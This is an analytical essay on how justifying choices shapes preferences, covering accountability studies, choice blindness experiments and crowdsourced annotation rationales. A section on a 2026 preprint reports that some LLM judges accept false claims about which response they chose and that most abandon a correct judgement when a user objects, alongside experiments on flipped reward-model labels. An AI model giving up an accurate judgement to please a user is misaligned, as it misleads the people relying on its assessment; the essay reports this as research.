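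Across 11 options in five kinds of product, being in the middle added 17.5 points on average. Accountability increased this by only 2.6 points, mostly because of two mouthwashes. For the other nine options, the compromise effect was on average about a point smaller among accountable students. Simonson wrote in his abstract that the attraction and compromise effects tend to be stronger when people expect to justify themselves, but only his pilot study supports this for the compromise effect. He points out that the instructions had less effect at two of the three universities, and that the predicted difference appeared among students at his own. It is hard to give that subgroup result much weight when the full sample shows almost no difference.

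*Context Effects without Context* (2005) offers a common explanation of the compromise effect, that a middle option might be the easiest to justify because it combines both attributes. Simonson had tested this by asking 100 other students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They expected less criticism of someone who chose a middle option, but they didn't think that choice would be easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" or as settling for mediocrity. The students expected dominating options to be both less open to criticism and easier to justify.

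A person who wants to avoid blame may choose differently from one who wants a good argument. The middle option is attractive to someone who expects others only to glance at her answer, but less so if she expects to speak about it for two minutes in front of the class, because "it was in between" gives her little to say.

### Choosing the option with the best argument

Shafir and colleagues built these findings into a more general account called reason-based choice. When a person can't easily tell which option is worth more to her, she looks for a convincing argument and picks the option it supports. She may do this to satisfy herself as much as anyone else, which would explain why the attraction effect also occurs in confidential choices.

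In one example, students considered a one-day sale. When the only offer was a popular Sony CD player for $99, 34% preferred to wait and learn more. When the shop also offered a top-of-the-line Aiwa for $169, 46% preferred to wait. Both players were bargains, but the students lacked an argument for buying one rather than the other. When the second player was an inferior Aiwa at $105, only 24% wanted to wait. Someone who simply buys whatever is worth most to her shouldn't become less willing to buy when a second good offer appears.

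The same option can also offer the strongest reasons both for choosing it and for rejecting it. In an imaginary custody case, one parent was average in every respect. The other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% of participants chose the second parent, and when asked which should be denied it, 55% chose the same parent. If participants had applied the same preference to both questions, the two figures would have added up to about 100%, not 119%. Shafir and colleagues think people look for good points when they select and bad points when they reject. Yamada's students, who listed only what they liked or only what they disliked about two paintings, showed a similar pattern.

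An unwanted extra can put people off a product even when they are free to ignore it. When a brand of cake mix came with an offer to buy a collector's plate, which most people didn't want, the share choosing that brand fell from 31% to 14%. Participants in a related study judged choosing brands with worthless bonuses harder to justify, and many of those who avoided the cake mix said they didn't need the plate.

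In this theory, a "reason" is any factor that affects a decision, whether or not the person could name it, so the justification someone writes down may not be her reason in this sense. Shafir and colleagues admit that almost anything can count as a reason after the fact. The theory is therefore more convincing where researchers used it to predict something new, as Simonson did with the compromise effect, than where it only redescribes a result. Shafir and colleagues also exclude choices based on feeling, citing Wilson and Schooler's work as evidence that analysing those choices may lead to a different and possibly worse decision.

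Simonson came closest to observing the search for arguments when he had 21 graduate students think aloud while choosing. One of them had earlier rated the importance of a supermarket's distance at 10 and of its variety at 4. The student was about to choose the nearest supermarket, then noticed that another one was both closer and better stocked than a third, and switched to it. It was still farther away than the first. Neither distance nor variety had become more important in anything the student said. We can write this as a bonus g for the option that dominates another, so that the student prefers A to B only when

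Σ w_k d_k > g.

The bonus g determines the choice only when A and B are close, and an audience appears to make g larger.

### Choices with real products

Other experimenters have found the attraction effect when participants received what they chose. Simonson cites two studies that found it when people played one of the gambles they had selected. Shafir and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. When the offer also included a plainly less attractive pen, 46% took the elegant one, though a difference of this size could be chance. They also describe a mail-order company that sold a bread-making machine for $279 and then added a slightly larger one for $429. Few people bought the larger machine, but sales of the cheaper one almost doubled. The company had no control group, so something else might have raised its sales.

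Yet shoppers seldom see products as pairs of numbers. In an electronics shop, they judge the picture by looking at the screens. *The Limits of Attraction* (2016) counted only five studies that had reported the effect with less stylized options. The way options are presented matters particularly when people must justify their choice, because arguing that one option beats another is safe only when everyone can see that it does. If two pictures look almost equally sharp, somebody in the class may disagree about which is better.

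The evidence for the effect of accountability is narrower than the evidence for the attraction effect itself. Simonson found the accountability effect in his main experiment and in a pilot study with 147 students, but he ran both studies, and both used students on marketing courses who chose from written descriptions.

### Attributes that look rational

Some kinds of attribute may also be easier to argue for. In *Lay Rationalism and Inconsistency between Predicted Experience and Decision*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues propose that people rely too heavily on attributes that seem rational, such as economic value, numerical specifications and functions, a tendency they call lay rationalism. They found that people favour the option that looks better on these attributes more often when they decide than when they predict which option they would enjoy.

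In 1999, Christopher Hsee used two chocolates to demonstrate that people don't always choose the option they expect to enjoy more. One chocolate was small, heart-shaped and worth 50 cents, and the other was large, shaped like a cockroach and worth $2. When one group predicted which chocolate they would enjoy more, 46% picked the cockroach, compared with 68% of another group who decided which one to have. If the two groups had similar tastes, at least 22% of people would choose the cockroach while expecting to enjoy the heart more.

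That doesn't prove they chose badly, since a prediction of enjoyment can be wrong and a person may have other uses for a large chocolate. But it shows that an attribute doesn't influence a choice just because it is easy to put into words. "It looks like a cockroach" is an easy reason to think of. The $2 price apparently counted for more because getting more for your money sounds like a sensible reason, while being put off by a shape sounds childish.

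Numbers may have the same advantage even when they add no information. *We've got your number* (2008), a news report on five later studies by Hsee, Yang Yang, Yangjie Gu and Jie Chen, describes buyers who relied on technical specifications even when they could experience the quality directly. A photographer might compare prints from two cameras, see no difference, and still choose the camera with more megapixels.

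Hsee didn't make anyone accountable in the chocolate experiment, so the result doesn't show whether accountability strengthens lay rationalism. It might well do so, since people presumably want to look sensible in front of others. An experimenter could test this by having half the people choose in front of a class.

### When an audience improves judgement

An audience can also make people think harder. Philip Tetlock argued in 1985 that people who must answer to an audience with unknown views criticise their own thinking in advance, because they can't simply say what the audience wants to hear. Simonson reports that Tetlock found accountable people less overconfident and less likely to let early information dominate their judgement. They were also less likely to blame someone's character for behaviour that the situation explained.

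Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that only some kinds of accountability encourage careful, self-critical thought. It works best when people learn of it before they have formed an opinion and don't know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and judges how people reached a decision rather than how it turned out. People who have already committed to a position tend to spend the extra effort defending it, and those who know the audience's opinion can just adopt it.

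Simonson's accountable students learned before choosing that they would have to answer to the class, whose views they didn't know. They spent longer on the questionnaire than the other students (25.7 minutes against 23.0), but the third beer, which almost nobody wanted, influenced them more. Changing the third beer changed the share choosing the $1.90 beer by 33 percentage points among accountable students and by 16 among the others. At least a third of the accountable students would therefore have chosen differently with a different third beer, compared with about a sixth of the others.

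The students' choices depended on the third beer, which should have been irrelevant to their own tastes. One possible defence is that they learned something about normal prices from it. Simonson made this less likely by giving everyone the range of values found on the market. The studies with gambles make it even less likely, because people knew the odds and prizes, which are all there is to know about a gamble.

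Simonson's results can be reconciled with Tetlock's if some errors survive scrutiny and others don't. A person who relies too much on the first thing she heard can notice this when she checks her reasoning. But a student who checks the argument for the $2.80 beer finds that it really does beat the $3.10 one. The argument is true but irrelevant, so more care may only make her more confident in it. Lerner and Tetlock similarly concluded that accountability can make a bias worse when the biased choice looks easiest to justify. Simonson also told students that the class would evaluate their decisions, whereas Lerner and Tetlock recommend evaluating how people make them.

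### Where an audience and private reasons lead to different choices

Expecting to justify a choice to others and listing reasons privately could shift the same person's preference in opposite directions. Women who privately listed reasons came to like the humorous posters more, apparently because they found good things to say about them. Many would probably have chosen the Monet if they had expected to defend their choice to an art class. The difference should be largest when people can guess what the audience respects and the option that is easy to praise in private is slightly embarrassing in public.

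People who can't guess their audience's tastes are likely to look for arguments that hold whatever those tastes are. A dominated option provides such an argument for the option that beats it, as it did with the beers. Wilson's account gives no particular reason to expect this effect when people analyze their reasons privately, because it concerns the features that come to mind about each thing rather than how the options compare. Adding an inferior copy of the Monet to the poster experiment would help distinguish the two explanations. The copy should increase the Monet's share of choices more among women who expect to justify their choice than among women who only write private reasons.

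Knowledge should also protect people less when they must justify a choice to others than when they only list their reasons. If someone's beliefs about a painting all favor it, listing them probably won't change her preference. But her employer may still dislike the painting, so she may choose something else to hang in the office even if she knows exactly what she likes.

The clearest test would let each person privately exchange what she took a few minutes later, with an assurance that nobody would find out. A woman who chose the Monet only to impress a class should then swap it for the cat she preferred, whereas one who talked herself into the cat while writing private reasons should keep it, at least until her usual preference returns.

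## Reasons given for a choice the person did not make

The women's reasons in the poster experiment closely matched their ratings, but the reasons could have either shaped their preferences or followed from them. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden addressed this problem by getting people to explain choices they hadn't made. If a person later likes the option she defended, her original preference can't be the cause, because it was for the other option.

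### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The participant pointed at one, and the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For some pairs, the participant then picked up the photograph and explained the choice. In three of these pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind the chosen photograph and slid that across instead, so someone who had chosen a blonde woman could end up explaining what they liked about a dark-haired one.

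Participants noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but the similarity of the faces made no difference. The researchers used the term "choice blindness" for a person's failure to notice that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected.

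Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had, so they can't have been the person's reasons for choosing the original. Other explanations fitted only the original, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said she had picked her for her smile. With the card trick, researchers can identify individuals who gave a false reason, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could show only that a group of shoppers had overlooked the position of the stockings.

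Independent raters judged explanations given after a swap to be as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that people invent their ordinary explanations too. The ratings don't show this, because a true account and an invented one can sound equally confident.

### Choosing between the same faces again

*Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the swap changed what people liked. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs and explained six of their choices, three of them after a swap. They rated both faces in a pair right after explaining that choice. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

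When there had been no swap, people picked the same face the second time in 93% of pairs. After a swap they did so in 57%, so the trick changed about 37 of every 100 second choices. These figures include trials on which people noticed the swap. When they hadn't noticed, they repeated their original choice in only 44% of pairs. Counting only those trials would make the effect look larger, but it might exaggerate it, because people with weak preferences may be less likely to notice a swap and easier to sway. In the final ratings, people rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points out of 10 higher than the other without a swap, and 0.2 points higher after one.

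Familiarity can increase liking, and people spend longer looking at the rejected face when they have to explain it as their choice. In a second experiment, Johansson and colleagues had 20 people hold a photo of the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it. These people repeated their original choice in 78% of those pairs, compared with 62% in another group of 20 who had explained a swapped face as their own choice. The researchers conclude that familiarity cannot be what changes the preference.

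Exposure to the face could still explain part of the change in preference. People who held the face they had really chosen repeated their choice in 88% of pairs, and people who explained a real choice did so in 83%. Compared with these baselines, the swap lowered consistency by 22 points and exposure without deception lowered it by 10. Each percentage comes from only 60 trials, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. In addition, only people in the swap group believed they had chosen the face, and only they explained why. Johansson and colleagues accept that they therefore can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the explanation.

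*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) included trials without any explanation. Participants in Singapore chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer. For ten pairs they only chose. For five they typed an explanation of their real choice, and for the other five they typed one after the face they chose had been swapped for the other. About six minutes later they rated each face separately. In these ratings, the 25 people who also completed a follow-up rated the face they had originally chosen higher than the other by 0.68 standard deviations when they had explained nothing, 0.91 when they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 after a swap.

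Explaining a real choice seems to have strengthened the preference behind it. Again, though, people looked at the face while they explained their choice, and nobody saw a face a second time without having to explain, so the second look may have caused the effect. When participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the three leads were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55, so any effect had gone.

Taya and colleagues also criticised the order of the ratings in the Lund experiments. Participants always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so a habit of rating the first face higher could look like a change of preference, and participants might repeat those ratings later. In the Singapore experiment, which avoided this order, people rated the face they had rejected above the one they had chosen in 24% of swapped pairs and 15% of unswapped pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

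More recently, the Lund laboratory itself found little sign that preferences change after an ordinary swap. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2023), 80 participants accepted 77% of swapped faces, even though the screen had a button for saying that they preferred the other face. But accepting a swapped face had no reliable effect on which face they chose later. These participants thought about their reasons silently and then picked one from a list of six. Perhaps an explanation affects people only if they compose it themselves, but the experiment didn't compare composing a reason with picking one.

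### Arguing for a political answer

Political opinions ought to be harder to change than judgments about which of two strangers is better looking, since few people have any stake in the latter. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) studied political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, and also varied whether people had to give reasons. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements, including one proposing that the Swedish state take over schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale.

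Half the participants read each statement aloud and said their answer. The other half also explained why they held that view. Participants in both groups could press a button to correct an answer, and they corrected about half of the false ones. They rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. The table shows the average movement towards the false answer on a 100-millimetre scale, calculated from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

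| What the person did with the false answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it, without having to argue | 3.0 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Corrected it, after being asked to argue | 3.9 mm | 1.7 mm |
| Accepted it, without having to argue | 19.6 mm | 10.5 mm |
| Accepted it and argued for it | 30.3 mm | 20.2 mm |

People who accepted an answer the tablet had altered and then argued for it moved about 10 mm further than those who only accepted it, and the difference remained a week later. Accepting the answer alone moved people almost 20 mm, so most of the change doesn't require an argument. A week later, 41% of the accepted altered answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the midpoint from where the person had started, compared with 12% and 17% of the answers the tablet had not altered.

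The 10 mm gap can't be attributed to arguing alone, because the researchers randomly decided who had to argue, but participants decided which answers to accept. Those who had to argue corrected 53% and 56% of the false answers in the two experiments, compared with 44% and 46% among the others. Neither difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for how strong and how confident people's attitudes were. If having to argue makes some people notice a false answer, those who still defend one may be the people who cared least about the issue.

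We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that out of 100 false answers, people who don't have to argue accept 55 and people who do accept 45, and that the ten extra corrections come from people who would otherwise have accepted the false answer without moving at all. Removing these ten raises the average movement of the other 45 from 19.6 to 24.0 mm, although nobody has moved any further. That would explain a little under half of the gap. To explain all of it, the ten people would have had to move almost 30 mm away from the false answer, which is hard to believe. So arguing probably did change the views of people who hadn't noticed the mistake.

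Comparing all the false answers, whether or not people accepted them, preserves random assignment. In this comparison, when people answered again a few minutes later, having to argue had added only 3.0 mm in the first experiment and 3.4 mm in the second, and neither figure was reliably different from zero. The average effect may have been small because being asked for reasons helped some people notice the false answer but made others more attached to it.

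People spent an average of 93 seconds explaining their answers in the second experiment. Those who talked for longer didn't move further towards the false answer if they had accepted it, but they did if they eventually corrected it. Strandberg and colleagues noticed that people who corrected the false answer often started by defending it, and suggest that even a little arguing can have an effect. Another possible explanation is that people who were unsure to begin with took longer. Since the experimenter was listening, some participants may also have felt committed to what they had said aloud, unlike the jam students, who wrote on sheets they expected nobody to read.

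Strandberg and colleagues propose that people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have said, much as they would work out someone else's opinion. A false answer gives a person misleading evidence about her own views, and arguing for it adds more such evidence. In Wilson's account, searching for reasons can change a person's preference by bringing different features to mind, even if she is not mistaken about what she chose. The two accounts make different predictions about someone who explains a real choice. If she is only learning from her own behaviour, the explanation should strengthen her preference, as it seemed to in Singapore. If she finds reasons that favour the other option, explaining her choice could weaken or reverse her preference.

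### Swapped responses in AI feedback

In the March 2026 preprint *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu applied the procedure to the kind of judgement that developers use to train reward models. Wu recruited 50 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels. For ten of the pairs, Wu then showed participants one response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected.

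Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu also had language models classify each justification by which response its content came from.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the response is not the one selected | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the response the person had selected | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

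One participant first chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then swapped in an answer that wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate. Hers was one of the 42 justifications that matched the swapped response, and it closely resembles what happened with the faces.

Wu interprets the 69 justifications that matched the original choice as a sign that people remembered their choice without consciously detecting the swap. But participants who didn't reread the response would write the same thing. In both cases, they were still defending what they had chosen. Among the unreported swaps with a justification specific enough to trace, 62% of the justifications supported the original response. The vague ones, such as "Good response. I like it", could have come from people who had changed their minds, people who hadn't,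 or people who were rushing.

Some participants probably noticed and said nothing. Nine who never objected to a swap during the task described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Evidence from pupil size, which tends to increase with surprise, is mixed. Johansson and colleagues cite unpublished work in which people's pupils widened when they reported a swap but not when they did not report one. Wu cites a 2025 study suggesting that some people notice without reporting it.

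Many participants may also have had only weak preferences. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some of the pairs were presumably close, and someone who barely prefers one response has little reason to object when the page shows the other as her choice.

Language models are reasonable raters for spotting explicit complaints, and two of them agreed perfectly on which justifications contained one. Deciding which response a vague sentence refers to is harder. Wu checked the classifications by hand, but when a second set of models reviewed the justifications that the first set had matched to the swapped response, the review still led to changes in 13 of them.

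A more basic limitation is that Wu never asked participants to choose again, so we don't know whether any of them changed their preference. The experiment also had no group that chose without giving a justification. The software recorded each choice before the swap, and nothing participants wrote afterward changed that record. Wu argues that people who silently accept a swap corrupt the training data, but in this experiment they would corrupt only the written justifications, not the labels. Annotation platforms don't secretly swap responses, and many keep both on the screen. The 91% therefore measures how often people silently accepted a swap, not how often a required rationale changes a label.

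### Language models told that they chose the other response

Developers sometimes replace annotators with an LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores responses. Wu tested fifteen such models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response from each pair and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

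Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. The models' own earlier answers were still in the text they were processing, so their situation differed somewhat from that of a person holding the wrong photograph. When Wu had the models give a letter without reasons in the first turn, four of them accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models still almost never accepted it. Some models seem to have relied on their written reasons to check the false statement.

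Disagreement was far more effective than misinformation. In another condition, the message correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median switching rate among thirteen models was 91% (Wu excluded two because of a coding error). A model that reliably reports its earlier choice may therefore still abandon it when a user objects.

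Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it agreed with the human label and weak if it didn't, which measures whether a model shared the annotators' taste more than how firmly it held a view. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are also much less capable than the strongest ones available now.

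### Flipping the labels

In a separate experiment without annotators, Wu examined how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 preference labels in the HH-RLHF training data and trained two kinds of reward model on the result. DeBERTa has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Gemma has 2 billion.

Wu measured each model in two ways on 8,552 pairs with their original labels. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that annotators preferred. The reward margin is the average amount by which the preferred response's score exceeds the other's. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing 32.6% halved it for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. At 50%, where the labels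 contain no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

A little algebra shows why the margin falls so much sooner. Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, and let s be the share of labels reversed at random. The probability that the data record a preference for A is then

p′ = (1 − s)p + s(1 − p), so that p′ − ½ = (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

As long as s is less than one half, p′ is on the same side of ½ as p, so a reward model with enough data will still rank A and B correctly, and its accuracy needn't fall. But the lead shrinks. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of two points corresponds to p = 0.88. Reversing 16.3% of labels gives p′ = 0.76, a lead of 1.1 points. The formula also implies that every lead should at least halve by the time a quarter of the labels are wrong. Gemma's margin shrank more slowly than that, so real training follows the formula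 only roughly.

A smaller margin does no harm if a developer uses the scores only to pick the best of several responses, because halving every lead leaves the order the same. But changes in the order do matter. Reversing 10% of the training labels changed which response DeBERTa scored higher in 11% of test pairs, and reversing 30% changed it in 20%. Accuracy fell by less than this because some of the changes corrected mistakes made by the version trained on the original labels.

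Wu then tested the models by having each pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selected responses improved on a random pick, and at 50% they didn't improve at all. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the original labels, so this shows how far the other models departed from it, not whether people would have liked the responses less. Wu also warns that even the model trained on random labels gave its top pick higher scores as it had more responses to choose from. This would happen whatever the scores meant, because the highest of 64 scores will nearly always beat the highest of two.

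The effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs whose responses were closest in score, the reward signal almost disappeared, and DeBERTa's preferences changed in 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the clearest winner changed only 23%. This is worrying because annotators are most likely to waver over close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the closest group, whereas annotators who answered at random would still get about half of them right. To do as much damage as Wu's reversals, rationales would have to push annotators towards the wrong response in nearly all of the close pairs.

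## Search results rated with a required excerpt as evidence

Asking for rationales appeared to make labels more accurate in a large comparison on paid annotation work. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, judge how relevant web pages were to a search. Some also had to copy out a passage that supported their rating. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues analysed the results further in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020).

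### The three designs

Workers saw a search query, a description of what the searcher wanted, and a web page. They chose one of four answers, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant", and earned five cents a page.

In the Standard design, workers gave only a rating. In the Rationale design, they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page as support. About 10% of the time they typed a fixed phrase instead because the text didn't help, for instance when the page was mostly pictures. In the Two-Stage design, one worker did the Rationale task, and four reviewers then saw the rating and excerpt, which the instructions attributed to someone called Tom. Each reviewer confirmed or changed Tom's rating and explained why in their own words.

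The researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages under each design, 10,500 in all. They compared these with expert labels from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A worker who called every page relevant would have matched the experts on 54% of the pages.

| Design | Accuracy of one worker | Accuracy of five workers, by majority vote | Agreement between workers (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
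|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rationale | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Two-Stage | 85% (one worker and one reviewer) | 96% | 0.85 |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the Rationale figures, so the higher accuracy doesn't depend on anyone reading them.

Expert agreement is easier to defend as a standard here than it was for jam, because TREC labels record whether a page is on topic, not whether anyone enjoys it. The standard can still go wrong. In a pilot study with different TREC labels, the workers and one researcher agreed with each other but not with the experts, and the team never learned why. For the main study, a researcher rated 200 of the pages without seeing the expert labels and matched them on 95%.

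### How much the labels improved

The published figures are not quite consistent. An agreement of 0.79 means that two workers who rated the same page matched at least 89.5% of the time. With five workers per page, at most about 7% of individual votes can have been in the minority. If the majority was right on 92% of pages, individual votes must have been right at least 85% of the time, but the reported figure is 80%. The same calculation for the Standard design gives at least 71%, but the reported figure is 65%. The 15-point gain for single workers is therefore uncertain, and the eight-point gain for groups of five is safer to quote. That gain shrinks to six points when reliable workers' votes are given more weight, because the weighting raises the Standard design's accuracy to 86%.

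The 10,500 judgments also came from fewer people than their number suggests. Each design attracted about 415 workers, but the 8% who rated at least 20 pages supplied about half the judgments, so a few dozen people had a large influence on each result. These people may not have been comparable between designs. Both tasks paid the same, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the Rationale task because they expected it to take longer. If those workers were the careless ones, the remaining workers would look more accurate even if pasting an excerpt had improved nobody's judgment.

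Kutlu and colleagues checked whether experience could explain the gain, using the 43% of their data that hadn't been lost. Workers who had rated at least 20 pages were right 63% of the time in the Standard design and 78.5% in the Rationale design. The other workers were right 61.5% and 74.7% of the time. So experience doesn't explain the gain, but equally experienced workers can still differ in how careful they are.

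### More thought or fewer guesses

McDonnell and colleagues offer several reasons why a required excerpt might help. People who have to support a rating may think harder about it. Someone tempted to click at random would also have to find a plausible excerpt for a random answer, which is about as much work as doing the job honestly. And an employer can check an excerpt easily, so a cheat is more likely to be caught. The researchers tested these ideas only "indirectly", by comparing accuracy with and without excerpts. The explanations all predict the same result, so the comparison can't distinguish between them.

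The agreement figures limit how much random guessing there could have been. If a share g of the judgments were random clicks, both judgments in a pair would be genuine only (1 − g)² of the time, and agreement couldn't exceed that. Agreement in the Standard design was 0.61, so g was at most 0.22. Guesses are right half the time, so removing all of them would raise the accuracy of single workers from 65% to about 69%, or from 71% to 77% using the corrected figure. Either increase is less than half of the gain. Workers must have shared many of the remaining errors, as would happen if several people judged a page by its title without reading further.

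That seems to support the idea that people read more carefully, but the timings are some evidence against it. Experienced workers averaged 29 seconds per page in the Rationale design and 27 in the Standard design. Since some of the 29 seconds went on copying the excerpt, they can't have spent much longer reading. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that experienced workers already form a rationale in their heads, and that the task only makes them write it down. But if they were already doing this, it is hard to see why their ratings became so much more accurate. Perhaps they spent the same time on more useful parts of the page, or perhaps the workers who stayed with the Rationale task were better to begin with. The extra time isn't always so small, either. When Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko asked annotators in 2007 to mark the phrases that supported their labels for film reviews, the work took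 twice as long.

Workers respond to whether anyone will check their work, even when nobody asks them for reasons. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Mechanical Turk workers marked the centres of cells in images. Precise marking was 7.2% lower among those who knew that nobody would check the results. Fear of getting caught therefore plausibly explains part of the effect on search ratings, although we can't tell from this study how much.

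### Whether the excerpt changed the attribute weights

A worker may judge a page by its text, pictures, layout and the reputation of the site. If she has to paste in sentences from the page, she may give the text more weight and the rest less. TREC's definition of relevance depends mainly on topic, so this change would make her ratings more accurate even if she had not been guessing before and thought no harder now. Higher accuracy is therefore compatible with the kind of change in weights that Wilson and Schooler proposed for jam, in this case towards the criterion the experts used.

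McDonnell and colleagues worried about such a change when they designed the task. They didn't ask for keywords because workers might then call any page that contained the query's words relevant. This sensible precaution implies that the kind of reason an employer asks for can influence the label.

An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by building pages the way Levine and colleagues built cartoon faces, varying the title, the pictures and the presence of a useful paragraph independently. If requiring an excerpt only reduced random clicks, every feature would predict the ratings better, but the ratios between the features' weights would stay about the same. Those ratios would change if raters weighed the features differently.

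The requirement also made "relevant" easier to support than "not relevant". One paragraph about dog adoption can prove that a page is relevant to someone who wants to adopt a dog, but no paragraph can prove that the rest of the page is irrelevant. One worker, rating a page for someone who wanted the website of a public radio programme, pasted in an advertisement for Adobe's Flash Player, and others wrote "N/A". A worker who is unsure might choose "relevant" because she can defend it, much as Simonson's students chose beers they could defend. Kutlu and colleagues considered asking for excerpts only with "relevant" ratings, but feared that workers would then choose "not relevant" to save effort.

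### Reviewers who saw the first rating

In the Two-Stage design, the first worker was wrong on 22% of pages, and the second stage corrected 82% of those errors without introducing new ones. The second-stage results probably describe the reviewers as a group, because the resulting accuracy, 96%, is the same as for all five judgments pooled. One worker and one reviewer together reached only 85%.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers were helped by having an excerpt to check, by knowing somebody else's answer, or by having to write an explanation, which makes their task closer to reasons analysis than the Rationale task was. Their agreement was high partly because all four saw the same rating and excerpt. Supplied reasons can influence people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that rationales written by language models changed how plausible people found an answer. In the search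 task, the reviewers rejected most of the wrong ratings, so any such influence did little harm. It could do more harm where there is no right answer to help a reviewer resist it.

Using the excerpts to filter judgments has the same problem. When the researchers discarded judgments whose excerpts didn't resemble anyone else's, the accuracy of five workers' pooled judgments rose from 92% to 96%, though Kutlu and others found in 2018 that similar filtering lowered accuracy. In matters of taste, this method would discard the judgments of people who like something for an unusual reason. Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whose truth is it anyway?* that annotators can validly disagree about an ambiguous text, and that a group can agree merely because its members have similar backgrounds.

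### Other tests of required reasons

Free-text reasons have a weaker record. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labelling study by Chang and others, in which asking workers to justify their answers didn't make the labels more accurate unless other workers then reviewed the justifications. In 2016, Drapeau and others had workers justify an answer, then reconsider it after reading an argument for the opposite one. Accuracy generally improved, but spending the same money on extra labels improved it more. Some dataset builders still assume a benefit. *e-ViL* (2021), a collection of questions about images, calls it "likely" that having to explain a label makes annotators pay more attention, but it had no comparison group that labelled without explaining.

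A later experiment with random assignment comes closer to testing the effect of requiring evidence. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate how misleading 368 news articles were. One group only read the articles. A second group had to search for evidence and paste in a link before rating. A third reviewed links that the second group had found and picked the best one.

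| Group | Correlation of one worker with one journalist | Correlation between liberal and conservative averages |
|---|---|---|
| Read the article only | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| Searched and pasted a link | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Reviewed other people's links | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The groups didn't stay equivalent after random assignment. Only 28% of the people assigned to search got through the qualifying stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read. The searchers also earned a dollar per article instead of 50 cents. The third group helps address the difference in qualifying rates, because 39% of its members qualified and their ratings improved as much as the searchers' did. Since they didn't find any evidence themselves, much of the benefit probably came from the information in the links. That would limit how far the result applies to giving reasons. Someone who looks up a news story learns facts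 that weren't in the article, whereas someone explaining why she likes a poster has only the poster and her own reaction to it.

Searching separately had an advantage once Resnick and colleagues averaged the ratings. The average of about 15 searchers' ratings predicted a journalist's rating as well as the average of three other journalists' ratings did, but even 54 workers from the third group did not match this. Workers in that group had looked at the same links, so they probably made some of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

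### Why the result may not carry over to tastes

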